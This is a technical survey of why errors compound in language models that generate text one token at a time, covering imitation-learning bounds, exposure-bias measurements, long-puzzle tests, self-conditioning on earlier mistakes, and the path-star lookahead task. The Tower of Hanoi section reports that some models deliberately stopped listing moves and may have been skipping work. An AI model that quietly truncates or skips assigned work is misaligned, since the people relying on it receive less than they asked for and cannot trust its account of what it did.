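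A model that picks one token at a time can avoid losing accuracy as sequences get longer. The reason is easiest to see with an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose a candidate model would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction *q* of all sequences. The chance that it agrees with all N recorded sequences is (1 − *q*)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−*q*N). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any candidate at least this bad agrees with all N sequences is at most |Π|e^(−*q*N), which is below δ once *q* exceeds ln(|Π|/δ)/N. Sequence length does not appear in this bound because one departure is enough to rule out a candidate, however long the sequence is.

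LeCun's arithmetic helps the developer here, because the compounding that makes small error rates a problem in long outputs also makes them easy to detect with long training sequences. A candidate with a 1% chance of error at each token has only about a 0.004% chance of getting through a 1,000-token recording without a disagreement, so one recording will almost certainly eliminate it.

There is therefore no fixed per-token error rate that training cannot get below. If the training data are enough to guarantee that at most 1% of sequences contain a departure, and each faulty sequence contains exactly one, the per-token error rate is at most 0.01% for sequences of 100 tokens and 0.001% for sequences of 1,000. LeCun's formula then gives at least a 99% chance of a flawless sequence at either length.

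The argument is harder when the expert sometimes varies, as any writer does, because a disagreement no longer proves a candidate wrong. The logarithm matters here because it makes next-token training equivalent to choosing the model under which the complete recordings are most probable, and statisticians have long known how fast that method converges. Foster and colleagues found that other common scores, such as counting wrong predictions, give a worse dependence on length even when the model can represent the expert. Learning from a variable expert is also slower, since the shortfall in score may shrink only in proportion to 1/√N, compared with 1/N for an expert who never varies.

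### What the bound requires

The theorem has several conditions, some of them demanding. One is that the model must use the same parameters at every step. If it had a separate predictor for each position, the number of possible models would be the number of possible predictors raised to the power T. Its logarithm would grow in proportion to T, so the bound would again depend on sequence length. Language models share their parameters across positions, but a longer task may still need a larger model.

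The result also applies to a total score with a fixed range, such as right or wrong for the whole answer. If each step can lose up to 1 point, the total loss can reach T, and the bound on it grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T². Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the set of models, expert corrections of the kind DAgger collects cannot improve on this bound.

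N is the number of training sequences, which must be as long as the outputs. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover two-hundred-page outputs from a model trained on two-page documents. If the total number of training tokens is fixed, making the sequences ten times as long leaves a tenth as many of them, and the bound on the squared distance becomes ten times as large. The bound then grows linearly with length, not exponentially.

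The numbers also become useless for large models, since by the same arithmetic a model with a billion parameters would need about ten trillion sequences to get the same guarantee. Real networks learn from far less data than such a count of possible settings implies, so the theorem is more informative about how error changes with length than about how large the error is. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best-scoring model in the set, which Bachmann and Nagarajan dispute for lookahead tasks.

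Foster and colleagues trained clones on tasks of various lengths and compared them with the expert. As the task got longer, the clone's shortfall stayed flat on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and stayed flat or shrank on the Atari game Beamrider. It grew slightly on a driving task, and it also grew on writing strings of correctly matched brackets. The theory allows for the bracket result, because longer strings can nest more deeply and may take a more complex model to get right. But the bracket task is the only one of the four that resembles writing text, so the experiments support the theorem least well in the case most relevant to language models.

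### When no available model fits

The assumption that the model can represent the expert is often false. Theorists call this misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the distribution it is trained on. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that perceives the road differently from the human driver it imitates. Rohatgi and colleagues point to language models of limited size that learn from all the text on the internet, and to small models trained to copy the output of larger ones. Cao and Vempala's sentence about prime factors is an extreme case.

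Rohatgi and colleagues use an approximation factor, C, to measure how close training gets to the best available model. If that model has a squared distance of 0.001 from the true distribution and C is 5, training with plenty of data produces a model with a squared distance of at most 0.005. They prove that for ordinary next-token training, C grows at least in proportion to the sequence length, T, and in the worst case has no upper limit.

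An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one training document in a thousand is in Finnish, the rest are in English, and the developer has only two models to choose from. Model A reproduces English exactly but gives each Finnish token a log probability 5 lower than it should be. Model B handles both languages, but its probabilities are slightly off everywhere, making its log probability 0.004 per token too low on average. Averaged over all the documents, A's log probability is 0.001 × 5, or 0.005, per token too low, so next-token training selects B.

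For generating text, A is the better choice. It never writes Finnish, but otherwise its output matches the training documents perfectly, so its squared distance from them is 0.001 at any length. B's small deviations add up. If they are spread evenly, its squared distance is about 0.02 after 10 tokens, 0.2 after 100 and 1.3 after 1,000. These are about 20, 200 and 1,300 times A's squared distance, yet B was selected in training. In the extreme case, A gives some Finnish token a probability of zero. The log of zero is minus infinity, so a single Finnish document would rule A out however good its English was.

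Rohatgi and colleagues reduce C to roughly T by smoothing the log score so that rare tokens can't dominate it, and by adding a new procedure for choosing among trained models. The smoothing requires access to the expert's own probabilities at each step. They also prove that C must grow at least in proportion to T for any score that adds up a separate loss for each token. This includes the scores used in interactive methods like DAgger, so expert corrections don't remove the limit.

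In principle, the data contain enough information to avoid it. The ρ-estimator, a statistical method that compares candidate models on whole sequences, keeps C constant at any length. In the example it would select A. But it has to search for a model that compares well with every other candidate, which takes far too much computation for models of realistic size.

Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether some faster method could do the same. They studied autoregressive linear models, in which the features of the text are fixed and training adjusts only the weight of each feature. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep C constant for these models, or even make it grow more slowly than every power of T. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they found an efficient algorithm that divides the factor by any constant the developer chooses, though it requires more computation.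 Their proof doesn't rule out an efficient method with C near √T, but they don't provide one.

These are worst-case results, and the factor multiplies an error that may be very small. If the best available model has a squared distance of one in a million, a factor of 1,000 raises it to one in a thousand. Larger models can reduce the error being multiplied, which may be part of why they write longer passages well. A model with a large distance may also still write well. The distance limits how much worse a model can score, but B might write good English with slightly unusual word choices.

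Ordinary next-token training also avoids the growth with length if some available model is close to the true distribution in χ²-divergence, a stricter measure that becomes very large when a model assigns far too little probability to even a few sequences. Model A does not meet this condition because of the Finnish. The growth therefore comes less from imperfection in general than from kinds of text to which the otherwise best model assigns almost no probability.

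### A claim of unavoidable exponential decay

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, makes a much stronger claim: that reasoning along a single unbroken chain loses its grip on the right answer exponentially fast, even in a task with no choices to explore. Take a question with two possible answers, each equally likely beforehand. Liao defines the decision advantage as 1 minus twice the error rate of the best possible guess at the right answer from the model's state at a given step. It is 1 if the state settles the answer and 0 if a guess would be no better than a coin toss. The theorem is that after L steps this advantage is at most

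ρ₀ · ηᴸ

where ρ₀ is the advantage at the start and η is a number below 1. If η is 0.99 and the advantage starts at 1, it falls to a half after 69 steps, just as the chance of a flawless run does in LeCun's formula with a 1% error rate.

The theorem requires η to be below 1, which Liao assumes. Under this assumption, called contraction, each step shrinks the distance between any two distributions over the model's state to at most η times its previous value, so every step destroys at least a fixed share of the information that separates a right answer from a wrong one. The theorem follows immediately from applying this bound L times. Liao acknowledges that the paper doesn't derive contraction from how language models work, and offers it as an idealization that researchers could test. The theorem also excludes backtracking, resets and any outside information that would correct the model's state.

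The assumption fails for a language model whose earlier text stays in its input. Each step only adds a token, so the old text can always be recovered from the new one. Two different texts therefore remain different however many tokens follow, and η is exactly 1. If the question and the early working were enough to determine the answer, they still are after 10,000 more tokens. A model may fail to use information that is far back in its input, or lose it when the text no longer fits, and in those cases something like contraction may occur. Whether it does, and how fast, has to be measured.

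Contraction doesn't always mean failure, either. In Miranda's chain with an error rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0.2, the difference between any two starting conditions is multiplied by 0.79 at each step. After 30 steps, it is practically impossible to tell whether the model started on track. Yet it is on track about 95% of the time, because the effects of earlier mistakes fade too.

Liao's experiments don't fill the gap. One simulates a walk along a line in which the experimenter inserts the backward steps. Another calculates how long an agent takes to find a secret sequence of actions without feedback, a set-up in which that time must grow exponentially. The only experiment with language models had Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o move through TextWorld, a text-based game. Agents with periodic resets and a rule against repeated moves explored more rooms and went back and forth less. But the set-up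 stored each model's answer for a given room and set of available moves, and reused it whenever the same input recurred. An agent that returned to a room could therefore get the same instruction and repeat the same moves, regardless of the length of its reasoning. Liao measured exploration and didn't estimate η for either model.

The paper's advice to break long work into segments with checkpoints between them may well be good, but it doesn't depend on the theorem, because a checkpoint that catches mistakes also helps a model with a constant error rate.

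### Why the growth rates don't conflict

The theorems measure different quantities and hold different things fixed as the task gets longer.

| Effect of length T | What is measured | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential fall in LeCun's formula | Chance of making no mistake at all | The error rate per step stays above a fixed level |
| Exponential fall in Liao's theorem | How well the current state reveals the right answer | Every step destroys a fixed share of the relevant information |
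| Quadratic growth | Worst-case total cost, up to 1 per step | The average error rate on the expert's recordings stays fixed |
| Linear growth, with recoverable mistakes | Total cost, up to 1 per step | The error rate in the learner's own situations stays fixed, and the expert could recover cheaply |
| None | Distance between the learned and true distributions of whole sequences | The model can represent the expert, and the number of full-length recordings stays fixed |
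| At least linear growth under misspecification | Distance from the truth compared with the best available model, in the worst case | No available model fits exactly, and training adds up a loss for each token |

The junction example shows how several of these results can be true at once. Suppose the data are enough to keep wrong turns to at most 1% of drives, whatever their length. The chance of a perfect drive is then at least 99%, which is the result with no dependence on T. If the driver can never turn back, the expected number of steps on the wrong road is up to 1 for a drive of 100 steps and up to 10 for one of 1,000, so it grows linearly. It grows quadratically only if the error rate per step stays the same on the longer drive, which would make a wrong turn ten times as likely.

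When a developer gives an existing AI agent longer jobs, the underlying model doesn't change, and nothing lowers its error rate to offset the extra steps. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues then doesn't apply. At best, it covers a developer who trains on many complete recordings of jobs that long, and a complete record of a week's skilled work is much harder to obtain than a web page. When a model works on jobs longer than those it was trained on, the theorems leave open whether it will recover from a mistake at the first chance, much later, or never.

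## Tests of whether a model's mistakes cause more mistakes

Researchers can test what a model does after a mistake by changing the text it has written so far and measuring how well it continues. The earliest such experiments used small models that wrote encyclopedia-style text. Later ones used arithmetic and puzzles, where a program can check every step.

### Early measurements on encyclopedia text

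*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested a model trained on Wikipedia articles. The model received the first 20 words of an unfamiliar article, followed by 20 to 60 words that were either the article's real continuation or one the model had written. It then wrote 20 more words. If exposure bias were a serious problem, the model would write much better after the real continuation, and the gap would grow with the length of the continuation.

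The advantage was tiny and didn't grow when the preceding text was longer. Scores for word overlap with real articles differed by about 1% at most. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave the new text 3.61 for quality after 60 real words and 3.59 after 60 of the model's own. For consistency with the preceding text, they gave it 3.93 and 3.80. Both gaps were about the same when the preceding text was 20 words long.

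He and colleagues also checked the model's next-word probabilities. Nobody knows the correct probabilities for real text, so they trained a small model on the output of a large one and treated the large model's probabilities as correct. The small model's probabilities were 1% to 3% further from the correct ones after passages it had written itself than after passages the large model had written.

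Replacing 30% of the words in a real passage with random ones lowered the quality score of the model's continuation by about 10%. But when the model continued from a passage whose words had been shuffled, the harm faded as it wrote more. Tianxing He and colleagues concluded that the model could recover by itself and that researchers may have overestimated exposure bias. They acknowledge that their tests would find no exposure bias in a model that picked each word without regard to the earlier ones, even though its output would be gibberish.

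Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They adapted Ross and Bagnell's bound so that the total error over T steps lies between εT, if errors don't accumulate, and εT². They tested a small version of GPT-2, which received 50 tokens of a Wikipedia article and continued it to a length of up to 512 tokens. Another GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia served as the expert. They measured how far the test model's probabilities were from the expert's at each token, both on real articles and on text the test model had written.

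On the model's own text, the total error grew faster than the length. The size of the effect depended on how the software picked tokens:

| How the software picks tokens | Extra error on the model's own text | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the five best continuations so far | 70% | 0.81 |
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 0.90 |
| At random, according to the model's probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
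| At random, with the probabilities made more even | 25% | 0.16 |

Human text scores 0.03 for repetition. GPT-2 once kept repeating one sentence about a naval blockade when it always chose the most probable token. Perplexity, which researchers calculate on real text, was a poor indicator of such failures. It correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with the error per token on real articles, but only weakly (0.40) with the error on the model's own text.

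Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as nearly quadratic. The curve does have that shape, but the totals are far below the theoretical worst case. Over 512 tokens, the worst case is 512 times the error without accumulation, while the totals in the table are at most 1.7 times that error.

The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Arora and colleagues found that the extra error grew roughly in proportion to length, so if random sampling, the method He and colleagues used, adds 39% over 512 tokens, it should add only about 5% over 60. That is not far from the 1% to 3% that He and colleagues measured on passages of at most about 100 words.

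The two experiments also used different measures. One used word-overlap scores, which show whether a short stretch of text looks like Wikipedia, while Arora and colleagues added up every deviation from an expert model. The expert model was trained only on real text, so its probabilities may be unreliable after a strange passage. Neither experiment shows whether errors of fact or logic multiply, because open-ended text has no reference answers to check against.

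### The dispute over long puzzles

Language models often fail on long puzzles, whose answers can be checked against a key. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues studied tasks that combine many small steps and argued that compounding errors set a basic limit on what these models can do.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning-trained models on several puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The method is simple and well known, but the models had to list every move.

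Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to about zero on larger puzzles. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included a step-by-step algorithm. Random sampling was not the main cause, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles with random sampling but failed at that size when the software always took the most probable token.

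A constant error rate doesn't explain these results. A model that solves the 31-move puzzle 95% of the time has an error rate of about 0.17% per move. At that rate, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about 66% of the time, and half its runs would reach move 400 without an error. In the experiments, the first error on eight disks typically came around move 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The error rate apparently depended on the size of the whole puzzle, not only on how many moves the model had already made.

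Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus. The comment pointed out that some models deliberately stopped listing moves, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here", and that some instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, although there were few trials. The comment spread widely, but according to The Decoder, Lawsen has since described it as a joke full of errors that was never meant as a genuine rebuttal.

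*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed the point about River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases and replied that the models already failed with three pairs of travellers, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The length limit is a weaker explanation. Lawsen's own corrected estimate is that 64,000 tokens can fit the moves for a Tower of Hanoi with at least 12 disks, and the collapse came well before that. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer hit the limit, so lack of space was not the main problem there.

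Sinha and colleagues interpreted the results differently. The models followed the correct plan for many moves, so they evidently had it but failed to carry it out. The programs that Lawsen collected support this, because a model that can write the algorithm doesn't lack the plan. But the puzzle results don't show what went wrong during execution. Shojaee and colleagues found that the models wrote shorter chains of thought on puzzles near and beyond the point of collapse. The models may have been skipping work, not just making mistakes in it.

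### A running total with nothing to plan

To study execution alone, Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets one word and must look up its number, add it to a running total, and reply with the new total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

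The researchers separated inherited errors from new ones. When they measured the accuracy of a single turn, they checked only whether the model had changed its previous total by the right amount. If a model wrongly answers 89 to "alarm" and then answers 58 to "coach", it has made only one mistake, because it correctly added −31 to the wrong total. For the horizon length, however, they required every reply up to that point to be right.

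The first tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although they needed no more knowledge for the task than smaller ones.

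The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added two numbers, so the individual operations weren't the problem. They did slightly worse over time when they added numbers from the prompt to a running total, and much worse when they also had to look the numbers up.

The accuracy of single turns also fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the conversation could have caused this, as could the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the conversation had the same number of turns, so differences in accuracy came from the errors.

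With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, largely avoided this problem and were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

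"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" suggests that self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when its earlier ones are in the context, comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation. Someone who finds ten wrong sums in a ledger has good reason to expect an eleventh, and a good predictor of text would expect it too. If this is right, self-conditioning differs from exposure bias, which is usually blamed on the text being unfamiliar to the model. In self-conditioning, the model would continue the text with more mistakes because it is familiar with writing by people who make them.

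Deleting old turns from the input can weaken the effect. Models kept going for longer when they saw only the most recent turns. This is possible because the task requires only the latest total from the history, but many real tasks depend on much older information.

### What changes when the model can reason

Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, in which they write a chain of thought before each reply. In this mode, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether none or all of the earlier replies were wrong.

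Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. The software also removed each chain of thought from the conversation after the reply, so the model worked on each turn more independently. The chains of thought didn't refer to earlier answers. Simply asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. That comparison is less clean because the researchers had to add artificial reasoning to the history to match the artificial answers.

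In a separate test, models received a long list of words in a single turn and had to reply with the final total. Without writing out their working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than about six words. Reasoning-trained models did far better. The table gives the longest list for which each model was right at least 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The last column gives the error rate that the simple formula would require for that result.

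| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

These error rates exclude any mistakes that a model made and then corrected in its chain of thought, because the researchers checked only the final total.

Adding numbers is also unusually easy for a long task, because the order doesn't matter and a model can in principle add many of them at once. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, where each multiplication has to build on the previous product. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without writing out their working, and reasoning again helped a great deal.

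Both tasks have one correct plan and one correct answer at each step. An agent on a real task can often choose among several good plans, and its actions vary in difficulty. To see whether self-conditioning matters on such tasks, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that the agent had kept repeating its mistakes in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These figures don't prove that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones, since an agent would also make repeated errors on a task that is too hard for it.

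### Later tests on other tasks and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the edited-history experiment on the leading models of late 2026, but several related experiments from that year show how far the result extends.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) edits what a model has already written in a long answer, varying the share of correct statements and the length separately. As in the running-sum task, later statements were less accurate when the earlier text contained more errors, and accuracy also fell with length when the share of errors stayed the same. The correctness of the whole answer so far had about twice the effect of the correctness of the last ten statements, so the harm doesn't come only from the most recent mistakes.

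In conversations, a model's own replies can make it lose track of the current state of things. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compared models' performance when the conversation included their own earlier replies, a complete supplied history, or only the user's messages. In the part of the benchmark where the difference was clearest, 17 models averaged 61% with their own replies and 75% in each of the other two conditions. Thinking mode didn't always prevent the loss. Kimi K2.6 in thinking mode scored 61% with its own replies, 81% with the supplied history and 84% with the user's messages alone. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro did no better when its replies were removed, and in another part of the benchmark Kimi did slightly better with its own replies than without them. Unlike Sinha and colleagues' edits, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of errors, because a model's own replies may also differ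 from the supplied ones in length and style.

The strongest evidence that reasoning is only a partial cure comes from Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning-trained models problems together with one or two wrong solutions. The prompt told the model to check each solution before writing its own. The researchers selected problems that were hard but not impossible for the best open models, and took the wrong solutions from those models' attempts. Averaged over the selected problems from four mathematics competitions, accuracy changed as follows:

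| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

Telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong did not restore the lost accuracy. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong one than the solutions they wrote from scratch were. Repeated revision could therefore lower accuracy further, and GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from round to round as it kept revising its previous answer.

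A difference between the tasks probably explains why Qwen3-32B's performance dropped even though Qwen3's thinking mode was found to be immune to earlier errors. In the running-sum task, a model in thinking mode can work out the next reply without paying attention to the earlier errors. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the wrong solution is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve, and the prompt tells the model to examine it. Debugging is similar to this experiment, because an agent that debugs its own program can't ignore the faulty code.

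The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that stronger models are less affected by earlier mistakes, though their scores could not fall as far and Cheng and colleagues tested them only on mathematics. But *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that wrong answers from earlier turns can lead even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to make mistakes, including on problems where they are initially confident.

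### Inherited errors and recovery

An early mistake can also ruin a result without making any later step less accurate. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records with thinking turned off and number each one. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then secretly raised the model's latest count by 10 at about the hundredth record. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and never corrected itself. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

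This effect differs from self-conditioning. The model still added 1 each time, so it made no new mistakes by Sinha and colleagues' measure of single turns, but the count stayed wrong to the end, like the light-switch log in Kääriäinen's example.

Serval also found that error rates can rise for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes. The model had to flag any record code it had seen before. Its error rate at this rose from 0.19% per record in the first half to 1.1% in the second, when there were more codes to remember and some repeats came after much longer gaps. When Serval put irrelevant text before each record, the model's counting, which had been flawless, failed in all 20 runs.

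Other experiments show frequent recovery. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, made one step wrong, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. In 27% of cases the model corrected the error, and in 45% it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. The other 28% ended in a wrong answer. A simpler way of sorting the outcomes put the failures at 43%, so the exact share is uncertain, but on either count most of the errors did not lead to failure. The models had originally solved all these problems, which probably made recovery easier than it would be on problems at the limit of their ability.

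In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning-trained models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tasks that reward step-by-step work, such as visual puzzles. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the ordinary models recovered more often.

Performance still declines with length in the newest models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for three-dimensional scenes in which a series of events must happen correctly. On one task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones, and so did Fable 5.1 when run through the coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it used its own coding tool. The benchmark doesn't separate self-conditioning from the added difficulty of a longer scene, so either could explain the decline.

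### Which assumptions of the formula fail

LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate, but in the tests the rate was mostly higher for longer texts and tasks. In smaller models, accuracy falls as the text gets longer, even if everything in it is correct. In the puzzles, error rates were higher from the start when the whole task was longer. A developer who applies the formula to a model's accuracy on single steps will therefore tend to overestimate how far the model can get.

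Self-conditioning begins after the first mistake and increases the number of later ones. It can't reduce the chance of a flawless run, because that chance depends only on the error rates while the history is still correct.

Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of steps while its history is correct and on 10% of steps after its first mistake. Over 100 steps, it has a 37% chance of a flawless run, the same as a model with a constant error rate of 1%. But it makes 4.3 errors on average, compared with one for the other model. If a researcher put its average error rate of 4.3% into the formula, the predicted chance of a flawless run would be only about 1%. The formula can therefore underestimate the chance of a flawless run when the error rate is measured on long runs that already contain mistakes.

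Models often recover from a wrong step, so the assumption that errors are permanent is too pessimistic. But the same model can recover in one setting and not in another. Qwen3-8B never corrected its altered count by itself, but did so almost immediately when given a reminder.

This matters for Miranda's two-state chain, which has constant rates of error and recovery. With an error rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0.2, the model is on track 95% of the time in the long run. If accumulated mistakes changed both rates to 0.05, that would fall to 50%. A model that self-conditions could therefore do well if it corrects its mistakes early, but much worse once several have accumulated in its input.

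## An experiment in which teacher forcing fails to teach lookahead

The teacher-forcing objection is about steps that a model never learns, whereas the models in the tests of self-conditioning and recovery could already do each step. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this objection by training several models on a small path-finding puzzle. The models learned to write most of each answer almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance at choosing the first step.

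### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node in the centre and several separate paths of equal length leading outward. Here is one with three paths and node 12 at the centre:

- 12 → 40 → 7 → 33
- 12 → 85 → 21 → 64
- 12 → 3 → 58 → 90

The task is to write the path from the start to a given end point, the goal. The model doesn't receive the paths laid out like this. It receives the nine edges, or links between neighbouring nodes, in random order. Each edge has the node nearer the centre first. After the list come the start and the goal, here 12 and 64:

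21 64 | 12 3 | 40 7 | 58 90 | 12 85 | 7 33 | 3 58 | 12 40 | 85 21 / 12 64 =

The correct response is 12 85 21 64. The 12 is only a copy of the start. The 85 is hard, because three edges begin with 12 and none of them shows which branch leads to 64. The rest is easy, since only one edge begins with 85 and only one with 21.

The puzzle is easy to solve backwards from the goal. The number 64 comes second in only one edge, "21 64", and 21 comes second only in "85 21". The next edge back is "12 85", so the path must start with 85. But a model that writes from left to right has to trace this route internally before it writes the 85, which makes the puzzle a lookahead task.

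### How revealed answers can spoil the training

With teacher forcing, the model predicts 21 from an input that already contains the correct 85. It can ignore the goal, look for the edge that begins with 85, and copy the other number. It can get from 21 to 64 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof. The horse was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer, and it got the answers wrong when the trainer was absent.

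The cheat is easy to learn. Language models commonly develop induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat what came after it, and following an edge in the graph taklittle more than that. More training data wouldn't make the model less likely to learn the cheat, because it gives the right answer on every training graph. The Clever Hans cheat fails even on the kind of question the model trained on, because nobody supplies the correct 85 when the model is in use. Many other shortcuts fail only when the questions change, for example when a model that learned to multiply short numbers is given longer ones.

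Training adjusts a model according to its errors. Once the model can look up 21 and 64 reliably, those nodes produce hardly any error, so they hardly change the model. Yet they could have helped it learn how to find the path, since the target path read from right to left is the chain of edges leading back from the goal. Only the first node, 85, still produces errors. Training on those errors shows the model which first node was right for this graph, but not how to find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call such a node an indecipherable token. A large enough model can still memorise the first node for each training graph, but on a new graph it picks a branch at random and follows it to the end.

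### Why the first node is hard to learn alone

A single lookup is easy to learn, so it may seem odd that a chain of them isn't. Bachmann and Nagarajan picture training as a search for a program with *l* steps, where each step is one operation from a set C of candidates. One candidate might be "find the current node in the list and take the number just before it". Others might take the number two or three places before it. If |C| is the number of candidates, the number of possible programs is

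|C| × |C| × … × |C| = |C|ˡ

With ten candidates, there are 100,000 programs of five steps and 10²⁰ programs of twenty.

The search is slow because a nearly correct program gets no credit. Suppose a program starts at 64 and goes to 58 when it should go to 21. If its next step is correct, it goes from 58 to 3 and gives 3 as the first node, which is wrong. On average, a program with one bad step does no better than a program with only bad steps, so training can't improve the steps one at a time. It has to find the whole combination at once, which takes time proportional to |C|ˡ.

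This argument depends on several assumptions, which Bachmann and Nagarajan list:

- The model has had no earlier training that favours the right program, such as worked examples of path-finding.
- The steps can all be different. If the model tends to use the same operation at every step, it has only |C| programs to try, ten instead of 100,000.
- The path is long enough. If only one node lies between the start and the goal, the model just has to find the node before the goal.
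- The graphs are too varied for the model to memorise the answers.

The second assumption is doubtful in the path-star task itself, because every step of the solution is the same lookup. Some networks can also do repeated lookups in parallel without learning a long sequence of separate steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge both points and describe their case as conceptual and empirical, not formally proven.

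In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) gave it a firmer basis by connecting it to the parity problem, which is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. They turn a string into a graph with two paths, upper and lower, that run side by side from the centre. The paths continue straight at each 0 and cross at each 1. The goal is always the upper node at the far end. The route to the goal begins with the upper node next to the centre if the paths cross an even number of times, and with the lower one if they cross an odd number of times. A model that can always name the first node on the route can therefore solve the parity problem.

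Parity is hard for the usual training methods to learn because changing any one digit reverses the answer, and knowing all but one of the digits reveals nothing about it. Researchers conjecture that the data and computation needed to learn parity grow exponentially with the length of the string. The proof by Hu and colleagues shows that some path-star problems are as hard as parity once the model has perfected the cheat. It doesn't establish that the randomly labelled graphs in the experiments are equally hard.

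### Results on new graphs

For each graph shape, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs with labels drawn from 100 numbers, then tested the models on new graphs of the same shape. The labels and the order of the edges varied, so the models needed a general method, but they never had to handle a longer path or an extra branch.

The experiment used three models. Two were Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. GPT-Mini has 12 layers and started untrained, while GPT-2 Large has 36 layers and had already been trained on ordinary text. The third, Mamba, also started untrained and is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. Training continued until each model fitted the training graphs perfectly, if it could. The two models that started untrained went through the data up to 500 times, because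 networks sometimes start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data.

The table shows how often each model wrote the entire path correctly. The path length includes the start node.

| Graph | Picking a path at random | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of length 5 | 50% | 49.8% | 48.9% | 48.5% |
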